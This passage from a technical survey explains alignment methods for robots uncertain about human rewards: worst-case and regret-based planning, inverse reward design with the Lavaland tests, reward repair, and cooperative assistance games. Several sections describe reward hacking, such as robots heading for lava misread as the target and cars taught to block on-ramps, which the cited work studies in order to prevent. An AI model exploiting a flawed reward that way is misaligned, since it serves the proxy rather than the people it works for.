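A robot that can't ask may still behave differently from a robot given the average reward to optimise, if it doesn't maximise the average. A *worst-case* planner judges each plan by the lowest reward it might have. The reward for filing the papers could be −20 and the reward for leaving them is 0, so this planner leaves them alone.

Leaving the papers alone gives up value by the robot's own estimate, because filing them is worth 1 on average and leaving them is worth 0. The loss grows as the robot becomes more confident that the owner wants them filed. At 99% confidence, filing would be worth 9.7 on average, and the worst-case planner would still leave them alone.

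Less extreme rules partly account for the probabilities. Brown, in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems*, describes using measures of risk from finance to train robots that do well under several candidate rewards at once. One measure averages over only the worst part of the distribution. If the robot averages over the worst half, filing scores −8 at the original 70%, so it leaves the papers. At 99%, filing scores 9.4, so it files them.

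Another option is to limit *regret*, the difference between the reward a plan gets and the reward the robot could have got if it had known the true reward function. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan (2012) chooses plans that minimise the largest possible regret, and chooses questions by how much they reduce that maximum. This is meant to produce a good plan without anyone having to specify the whole reward function precisely. The three rules compare as follows when asking a question reduces the reward by 2.

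| Rule | File at once | Leave | Ask | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | 0 | 5 | Ask |
| Best worst case | −20 | 0 | −2 | Leave |
| Smallest possible regret | 20 | 10 | 2 | Ask |

The worst-case planner won't even ask, because the owner might say "leave them" and the robot would have bothered her for nothing. So extreme caution can remove the main benefit of uncertainty, which is giving the robot a reason to find out what she wants.

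When Filan asked why a robot should accept a lower average, Hadfield-Menell answered that the robot's belief probably leaves out some of the ways things can go badly wrong. A designer could try to include every possible catastrophe in the belief with the right probability. Risk aversion is a rougher way to allow for catastrophes without specifying each one.

Risk-averse planning still requires the designer to choose a fallback, and doing nothing is a safe choice only if there is good reason to think so. Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely until he specified a point on which all the candidate rewards agreed. In the desk example, they all give 0 for leaving the papers. If the owner might lose 30 because she needed the papers filed today, leaving them would have a worse worst case than filing them, and the same cautious planner would file them.

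### Is the objective still fixed, one level up?

The uncertain robot still maximises a quantity that a designer chose, the expected value of its owner's reward, so it can seem that nothing has really changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", yet they end the same paper by recommending that designers not put a specific purpose into the machine at all.

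The objection is mathematically correct. We can treat the owner's true reward as a hidden part of the state, as Dragan does. A single reward function then covers every case, and the robot can use ordinary methods for planning with hidden information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this step to make their model easier to solve.

The robot's design fixes whom it serves but leaves open what counts as success. A taxi driver has a fixed job in this sense even before her passenger gives an address. She will drive to the station or the airport, depending on what the passenger says, without being retrained.

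The two robots respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the owner walks in as the robot reaches for the papers and says, "Leave those, please." A robot with a fixed reward of 1 for filing still values filing at 1. It may use her words to predict that she will get in the way, but not to judge whether filing is good. The uncertain robot lowers its expected value for filing towards −20 and stops. LeCun is right that people can edit a machine's objective, but the owner stopped this robot without doing so.

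A designer could get the same behaviour from a fixed reward by adding a penalty for filing papers after the owner has said no. But the designer would also need a term for "those are for my two o'clock" and another for an irritated look. This is the incomplete contract problem again. A model of the human gives the robot a general way to interpret remarks the designer didn't list.

The objection still partly holds, because a designer has to supply both the human model and the *prior*, the belief the robot starts with, and an overconfident prior can make the robot act as if its reward were fixed. Suppose the designer sets the chance that the owner wants the papers filed at 97% when it is really 70%. The robot then expects her answer to add only 0.6 to the payoff, so if asking reduces the payoff by 2, it files without asking. Its owner gets 1 on average, whereas a robot with the right prior would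 have asked and got her 5.

A robot can be too uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that chooses between acting and letting a person decide. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to hand over the decision but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

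The worst mistake is to leave the true reward out of the prior, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. If the owner wants the papers sorted by date and left on the desk, and the designer allowed only for "file" and "leave", no amount of evidence will lead the robot to the right answer. As Filan put it, you can recover if your prior is off by a factor of two, but not if it excludes the truth. Hadfield-Menell agreed that missing features are the central difficulty. He gave the example of Facebook, which can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

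The designer now has to choose a prior over rewards instead of a single reward, which is somewhat easier. A stated reward has to lead to the right behaviour in every situation the robot meets, whereas a prior has to include the true reward and give it a reasonable probability. The robot can then learn much of the rest from evidence, provided its model of the human is sound. For a product with many users, Hadfield-Menell suggested fitting the prior to data about them. Designers can also use the reward they would have written anyway as evidence.

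## Treating the stated reward as evidence

Alice, the engineer whose robot encountered lava, wrote a reward that worked on every map she tried. A robot can treat that reward as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. This is a middle position between taking the reward literally, as a fixed-reward robot does, and ignoring it to learn only by watching people.

We interpret each other's words in much the same way. If a friend says that some of the apples are red, we take her to mean that some aren't, because otherwise she would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this comparison in *Inverse Reward Design* and propose that a robot should interpret a reward in light of the setting its designer wrote it for.

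Asking designers for rewards is still useful in practice. Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can steer a seven-jointed robot arm motor by motor, but people can say how far the hand should stay from a vase and leave the robot to work out the movement.

### From the reward back to the designer

*Inverse reward design* means inferring the true reward from the stated one. It assumes that the stated reward tends to produce behaviour that scores well on the true reward in the environment the designer is designing for.

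Write r̃ for the stated reward and π<sub>r̃</sub> for the policy the robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised r̃. As before, V<sub>r</sub>(π) is the expected total reward of policy π if r is the true reward. The chance that a designer with true reward r writes r̃ is then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, V_r(\pi_{\tilde r})\right)}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_{r'} \exp\left(\beta\, V_r(\pi_{r'})\right)$$

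This is the noisily rational model from the coffee example. The options are now all the rewards r′ that Alice could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing them. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, V_r(\pi_{\tilde r})\right)}{Z(r)}\,P(r)$$

Suppose the robot can reach the target on Alice's training map in 5 steps by crossing one cell of grass, or in 7 by going around it. Each step reduces the reward by 1. Alice gives grass a weight of −4, so the robot goes around. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her true weight on grass being 0 or −4. To keep the calculation short, we can assume these were also the only two weights she might have written, and set β to 1.

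| True weight on grass | Value of going around | Value of crossing | Chance Alice writes −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −5 | 12% |
| −4 | −7 | −9 | 88% |

The robot's belief that Alice dislikes grass rises from 50% to 88%. Going around is worth −7 under both candidates, so the numerator of the formula is the same for each. All the evidence comes from the *normalising constant*, Z(r), which accounts for what else she could have written.

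If Alice had written −400 instead of −4, the robot would have taken the same route and drawn the same conclusion. It learns from the behaviour her number produces in training, so the number's size matters only if it changes that behaviour.

Z(r) also makes the calculation hard. The weights can be any real numbers, so Alice could have written infinitely many rewards. For each one, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

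The first method draws a limited number of alternative rewards at random, plans once with each, and adds up the results. It worked better when the sum also included the behaviour that would be best under the candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis suggests this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often accounts for much of the total, and the best behaviour supplies that term.

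The second approximation replaces the rewards Alice might have written with the paths ξ the robot might have taken:

$$Z(r) \approx \left(\sum_{\xi} \exp\left(r(\xi)\right)\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. β is higher when the robot believes Alice is better at writing rewards.

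### What to do about lava

Alice's training maps contained no lava, so every weight on lava gives the same values in training and the same Z(r). The robot therefore keeps its prior belief about lava. Suppose that prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10, and the robot must choose between a 5-step route that crosses one lava cell and a 9-step detour.

| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
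|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that plans with the average weight takes the short route through the lava, because averaging turns its uncertainty back into a single reward. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Inverse reward design therefore makes the robot uncertain about lava, but the robot also needs a cautious planning rule to avoid it.

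That caution saves 6 points if lava is as bad as the robot assumes. It loses 4 if lava is harmless, and 14 if the unfamiliar cell is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. If no training map contained gold, the robot would have no reason to treat Alice's weight for gold as evidence of what she wants, even if she had thought about gold and given it +10.

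The starting belief also determines how far the robot will go to avoid something new. With these weights, it accepts a detour of up to 14 steps. If the possible weights ran from −100 to +100, it would accept one of up to 104. Training gives no evidence about which range is right, so the designer has to choose it.

Asking Alice first may be better than choosing either route straight away. If she can tell the robot the weight on lava, it will earn −9, −5 or 5 depending on her answer. The average is −3, which is 2 points better than taking the short route without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions like this to be key to dealing with misspecified rewards.

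Worst-case planning also needs a *reference point*. Adding a constant to every route's value under one candidate reward doesn't change the robot's belief, because Alice would still write the same things. The belief therefore determines only how routes compare under each candidate, while a worst case compares totals across candidates. If we measure both routes against the detour, the short route scores −6, 4 or 14. Its worst case is −6 and the detour's is 0, so the robot takes the detour. If we measure both against the short route, the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. Its worst case is now −14 and the short route's is 0, so the same robot with the same belief drives through the lava.

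### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves in four directions across dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

There were four conditions. In two of them, the robot's sensors identified terrain directly:

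- **Side effects.** The robot could detect lava, but the training maps had none, so they gave no evidence about its weight.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.

In the other two, the robot received 50 noisy numbers for each cell, and nothing in them was labelled as lava. Alice had in mind a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass:

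- **Raw observations.** She fitted a linear formula that predicted these rewards from 1,000 sample cells.
- **Classifier features.** She trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and attached the rewards to the labels.

The robot that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning touched lava less often than the robot that took the reward literally, in tests of both side effects and reward hacking. When it worked from raw observations, it avoided lava even though Alice had never built a lava detector. Some of the rewards that explained her behaviour in training would have penalised the unfamiliar readings, and the robot planned for the possibility that one of those rewards was correct.

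Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell one of three wrong labels, so on a map with several lava cells there was a good chance it would label at least one a target. The literal robot then headed for that cell. The uncertain robot also saw only the classifier's output, so it had to use this distorted version of the terrain to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and to work out how unsure to be about that reward. A designer who simplifies the robot's observations may therefore hide the signs that something is new.

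The results also depended heavily on the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first compared six versions of it, using the side-effect and reward-hacking set-ups. The biggest improvement came from taking the worst case separately at every step. The robot represents its belief by a sample of candidate rewards, so a worst case over the whole route works only if a single candidate assigns pessimistic values to every kind of terrain. The best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training, which gave it something familiar to fall back on. They suspect this worked because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. They also chose the planner using two of the conditions they later tested it on, which may have inflated the results for those conditions.

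"Inverse Reward Design" reports other limits. All its rewards are weighted sums of features, and if Lavaland had described terrain by colour values, probably no weighted sum would have come close to the true reward. The method must solve planning problems while inferring the reward, which is slow in a complicated world. It also assumes that designers err at random, though real designers may make the same mistake every time.

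### Several rewards, or several questions

No person wrote a reward for the Lavaland experiments. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes later studies in which people did. Participants saw a path that a hidden true reward had produced, then moved sliders to set the weights until the robot's path matched it. They did this in two ways: once with a single reward for several environments, and once with a separate reward for each. In the second version, the robot combines the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods:

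$$P(r \mid \tilde r_1, \ldots, \tilde r_N) \propto P(r) \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(\tilde r_n \mid r)$$

The robot calculates the likelihood of each stated reward using the environment the designer wrote it for. It then looks for a true reward that explains all the stated rewards, so the designer no longer has to find one set of weights that works in every environment.

Thirty people tried this on grid maps and sixty on a simulated arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. In both studies, writing separate rewards took less time than writing a single reward and led to significantly less regret in new environments. People also found it easier. On the grid maps, they rated the ease of writing separate rewards at 5.49 on a seven-point scale, against 2.35 for the single reward. Also on the grid maps, treating the single reward as evidence gave better results than optimising it directly, but writing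 separate rewards gave the best results.

This is the best evidence that the method works with real designers, though copying a path on a screen is easier than deciding what one wants. The participants also had a slider for everything that mattered, so the studies don't test what happens when a designer forgets something.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the robot choose what to ask the designer. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a flight-shopping assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets about overnight flights and sets weights only on price and stops. She sees the assistant choose the right $7 flight and considers the job done, but it later buys an overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design learns from her reward only that the $7 flight was best, not how she would rank the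 others.

The robot offers Alice two rewards that ignore stops. The first leads to an $8 daytime flight and the second to a $6 overnight flight. She prefers the first, so the robot learns that she wants to avoid overnight flights, even though she would buy neither ticket. Offering a short list also makes Z(r) easy to compute, because the sum covers only the rewards on the list. In another version, Alice adjusts the weights of a few features while the robot holds the rest fixed.

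In simulations with 20 questions, carefully chosen questions led to much less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Even randomly chosen short lists overtook that method after about five questions. But a program played Alice, and its errors exactly matched the robot's model of human error. The robot also chose the questions from which it expected to learn most about the reward, whether or not the answers would change what it did.

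Mindermann and colleagues found that a robot can become confident and still perform badly if its starting belief rules out the true reward. This happened when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the robot considered only weighted sums. They also concede that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in training. This is the lava problem again, and they suggest designing training environments that contain the missing feature.

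### When the stated reward is bad even in training

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's reward worked where she tried it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study rewards that fail even there. A reward for average traffic speed, for example, might teach self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. They also doubt that most people can supply a sensible prior over rewards.

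Their method keeps the stated reward and adds a learned correction, g:

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = \tilde r + g$$

The method trains a robot on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller. A person says which run in each pair is better. If the stated reward already agrees with the person's choice, the method aims to leave it unchanged. If not, the method favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better one's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. It then repeats the process with the repaired reward.

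Repairing the reward took far fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch on problems designed to invite reward hacking, although the preferences were simulated. The result supports both sides. A flawed reward still contains a lot of useful information, as inverse reward design assumes. But the repaired reward is a single function that doesn't represent uncertainty about what people want, which is close to what LeCun recommended. The method also relies on someone noticing the bad behaviour before the robot does harm.

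Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning but replace the belief with a set of possible rewards. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the stated one in the situations a reference policy visits, then plan for the worst reward that fits. With both rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and V now standing for discounted average reward per step, they prove that

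$$V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \rho\,V_{\tilde r}(\pi) - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - V_{\tilde r}(\pi)^2}$$

Here χ² measures how far the situations the new policy visits differ from those the reference policy visits. The first term rewards the robot for pursuing the stated reward, and the second penalises it for departing from the reference policy. The penalty is multiplied by 0.44 when the correlation is 0.9 and by 0.8 when it is 0.6, so a lower correlation means the robot has to stay closer to the reference policy.

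In five simulated environments, this approach did better in the worst case than Laidlaw's method of staying near a reference policy. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad anywhere else, so the approach rules out unvisited situations whether they contain lava or gold.

### Rewards written by machines

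If a language model writes the reward, it is less clear whose wishes the robot can infer from it. *RDA* (2026) defines the writer's task as finding the reward whose trained policy scores highest when compared with an instruction. By working backwards from such a reward, the robot would learn which behaviour scores well. The user's instruction is more direct evidence of what she wants, and the reward mostly adds the model's interpretation of it. The assumption that errors are random may not hold either, since Wang and colleagues describe specific ways in which rewards written by language models go wrong.

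Some newer systems measure a language model's uncertainty as it writes a reward. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses this uncertainty to help design rewards without running simulations. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises an earlier system, Eureka, for wasting rounds of revision because it doesn't handle this uncertainty. Measuring it may well save computation. But a model can be confident in its code and still be wrong about what the user wants, so its confidence is a poor substitute for a belief about her preferences.

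Other researchers go back to the user to find what is missing. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that people leave out because they picture the task differently from the robot. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models suggest questions about goals missing from a robot's task file, and another language model answers in place of the designer. A real designer may find the questions harder to answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could state their preferences given enough time, but don't know which specification is right when they have almost no time.

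In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns its reward from demonstrations. These raise the same difficulty as Alice's maps, because a person may never demonstrate something that matters. The robot detects which features the demonstrations have left unclear, names them in ordinary language, and asks for new demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real Franka arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passively collected demonstrations.

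## Assistance games: one shared reward that only the human knows

When the arm that Merker and colleagues built asks for a new demonstration, the person and the robot are already working together. She can choose what to show, and the robot can choose what to ask for. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the robot as an onlooker and assumes that the person behaves as she would if it weren't there. Someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the first cups are bad.

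"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a model of the same name (CIRL), now usually called an *assistance game*. The human and the robot both act, and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

### The elements of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a person and a robot preparing a meal. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). On each turn, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The person can't tell the robot which meal she wants, which represents the difficulty people have in specifying their wishes.

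| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both can see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| A<sup>H</sup>, A<sup>R</sup> | The human's actions and the robot's | Prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or wait |
| T | How likely each next state is, given both actions | The chosen units appear on the counter |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which determines the reward | Sandwich, soup |
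| R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) | The shared reward | 1 for the right meal, 0 otherwise |
| P<sub>0</sub> | The starting distribution over states and θ | Empty counter, each meal equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, if only the finished meal matters |

A draw from P<sub>0</sub> sets the first state and θ, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how likely each value was. On every turn they both see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so the robot can't use them to work out what the human wants.

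An optimal pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta) \,\middle|\, \pi^H, \pi^R\right]$$

The human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot gets her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because her reward is also its own. Both incentives come from the shared reward, though the formula has no explicit term for teaching or learning. In a related model from economics, the principal–agent problem, an employer designs incentives for an employee who has her own desires. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, so whatever goes wrong between it and the human comes from what the robot doesn't know.

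In an older model by Alan Fern and colleagues, a robot also helps a person whose goal it doesn't know, but the model treats the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her as a second decision-maker, which allows her to teach the robot.

### Why the belief is all the robot has to remember

Planning for two players who have seen different things is hard, because each has to allow for what the other may know. In the general problem, the computing time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a technique from control theory. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "wait if you want a sandwich, prepare tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her own θ,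 and the coordinator learns about θ from her action.

A single decision-maker now faces a problem that is partly hidden, called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Standard planning methods exist for POMDPs. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

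In a POMDP, the best plan depends on the past only through the current belief. The robot can see the world state in this game, so its belief is about θ alone. Suppose two different sequences of events both end with one unit of meat on the counter and a 60% belief that she wants a sandwich. The robot has the same options with the same prospects after either sequence, so the same plan is best and the robot doesn't need to remember which sequence took place. This works because θ is the only thing she knows that the robot doesn't. If she had also looked in the fridge, the robot would have to keep track of what she might have seen there.

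The coordinator chooses from |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> rules, because each rule assigns one human action to each possible θ. With four actions, there are 16 rules for two meals and 4,096 for six.

The reduction also requires that somebody can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible with a real person, though they suggest the results might help to train people to teach better. According to the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Hadfield-Menell regards the game as a definition of what it would mean for a human and an AI system to be rational together, when the system can observe so little of her preferences. This gives designers a goal, but it doesn't ensure that the person will act as the definition prescribes. She may not know θ either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people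 who are still learning what they like, and finds that a robot that ignores this can leave them worse off than having no robot.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that doing a task well and teaching it well can require different actions. A person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

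Like the office robot whose owner was away, this robot can't learn any more once it is working alone, so it needs only the average value of θ. Ninety paperclips are worth 90 times that average, and 50 of each are always worth 50. The robot therefore makes paperclips if its average θ is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she is an expert who considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02, instead of one of each, which are worth 1. She would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects expert behaviour therefore infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25.

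| She makes | Worth to her | Robot's average θ | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 of reward on her own work by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. She does prefer staples, but making two would lead the robot to think her preference is much stronger than it is.

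The same comparison gives the whole range in which she should do this. Making one of each earns 51 in total. Making two staples earns 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), or 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips earns 92θ. So one of each is best when

$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad 51 \ge 92\,\theta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554.

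The robot can no longer treat her as a simple expert, so it interprets her choices differently, but its behaviour stays the same. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Its average estimate of θ is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If it sees two staples, its average estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. Neither player has a reason to change again, so their pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*.

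Teaching makes little difference for most people in this example. If every θ is equally likely, expert demonstrations earn 69 on average and teaching earns 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all of the reward lost to the robot's ignorance, but only people with fairly balanced preferences were losing any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove a modest theorem, that in some games an expert demonstration is not the best thing to show a robot that expects expert demonstrations. They also warn designers to expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour the robot assumes, because those users are trying to help it.

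### Teaching on a grid

Larger problems need a shortcut. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the human choose the path τ that maximises

$$\theta^\top \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ<sub>θ</sub> is the average total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is her reward for the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about her weights, and η sets the balance between the two terms.

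They tested this in a simulated grid. A program playing the human steered the robot for the first half of the time, then the robot acted on its own from a random starting cell. The reward had either 3 or 10 features, each based on closeness to a known point, and they drew 500 sets of weights at random. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both good areas, and the robot learned the whole reward much more accurately.

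Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures. The robot lost less reward by acting on what it had inferred, and the inferred reward was closer to the true one on both measures of the distance between them. On the two distance measures, teaching had a larger advantage with 3 features than with 10, which the paper interprets as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, which β controlled in the coffee example. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. If it assumes that she moves at random, it can learn nothing from her path. If it assumes that she always moves perfectly, too many different rewards predict the same path, so she cannot show which one is hers. Assuming some noise lets the robot learn from small differences in her behaviour. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly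 how the robot would learn from it, and few real users would know this.

### Learning while acting

In both of these examples, the human finishes teaching before the robot starts work. Many systems likewise learn a reward first and then optimise it. In a full assistance game, the robot can do both at once. *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a talk abstract from the Machine Learning Reading Group @ CUED, describes this as a single policy that infers preferences and acts on them.

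In the kitchen example, the robot can do useful work while it learns which meal the person wants. Suppose they have two turns each, so together they can prepare four units, all of which are needed for soup. If the robot spends its first turn only watching, they can prepare at most three and cannot make soup, however well the robot has learned what she wants. But both meals need meat, so the robot can prepare meat on its first turn while watching what she does, then commit to a meal on its second.

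The robot also has no reason to ask which meal she wants before its first turn, because it will prepare meat whatever she answers. By its second turn, her first move may have made the answer obvious. A robot that learns what she wants before acting must choose its questions without knowing which answers will matter. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes a similar point about programs that try to predict a user's next step, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's.

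Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), Shah and colleagues showed that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

Learning first keeps one advantage of a fixed reward, which is that engineers can check the reward before the robot moves. If the person will be away while the robot works, the two approaches are equivalent.

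When she is present, the difference can be large. Malik and colleagues solved the kitchen game with three ingredients and compared it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human behaves as if alone. In that case, someone who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients, and someone who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread. If the robot sees bread, its belief in the sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%. In the assistance game, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich.

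The pair playing the assistance game prepared the right meal every time, while the other pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes. Most of this advantage depends on the human teaching the robot. In another simulation with four recipes, a human who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she sometimes chose badly. A human who behaved as if alone got it about 70% of the time if she chose perfectly and about 40% if she sometimes chose badly. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people and found some encouraging signs that people do teach, but they call the study very preliminary.

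### The computing bill

The standard objection to assistance games is that nobody can compute the optimal policy. The robot has to plan for every reward the person might have and every way she might reveal it, rather than for a single fixed reward. If it can't find the optimal policy, the theorems about that policy don't apply to it, and a good plan for a roughly correct reward might serve her better.

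Malik and colleagues removed one large source of the expense. The coordinator had to search through every rule that the human might follow. They noticed that this is unnecessary, because she knows θ. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can work out directly which action is best for her. Write σ for a robot plan, made up of an action a<sup>R</sup> now and a follow-up plan v(a<sup>H</sup>) for each thing she might do. The value of σ in state s, where s now includes θ, is

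$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Malik and colleagues replace the search through rules with a maximum over the human's action a<sup>H</sup>, and prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. This reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of about |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup>. They can also replace the maximum with an average over her likely actions, which lets the robot plan for someone noisily rational, whereas the original reduction required her to be perfectly rational.

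With two ingredients, the time needed to find the best robot policy changed as follows.

| Recipes | Rules for the human | Standard method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third ingredient made the standard method exceed its two-hour limit, while the improved one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues built the same idea into approximate methods, which handled games with up to seven ingredients, including one with about ten billion states. That is impressive for a kitchen with two cooks and a handful of recipes, but a real robot arm moves continuously and a real person's goals aren't limited to six options. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their work is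 still far from the real world.

### A guarantee, and a limit on guarantees

Their method plans for both players together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead ask what happens when the human and the assistant have to learn to work together well by trial and error. The two play many short rounds, and the human's preference may change from one round to the next. In each round she takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant sees the reward after each round.

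A policy for the human maps each preference to an action, and a policy for the assistant maps each of her actions to a response. Even small games have a huge number of these pairs. With ten preferences, five human actions and ten responses, there are about a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the best of them, chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds, the *assistance regret* is

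$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward they actually received in round t and α is the share of the best total that we hold them to.

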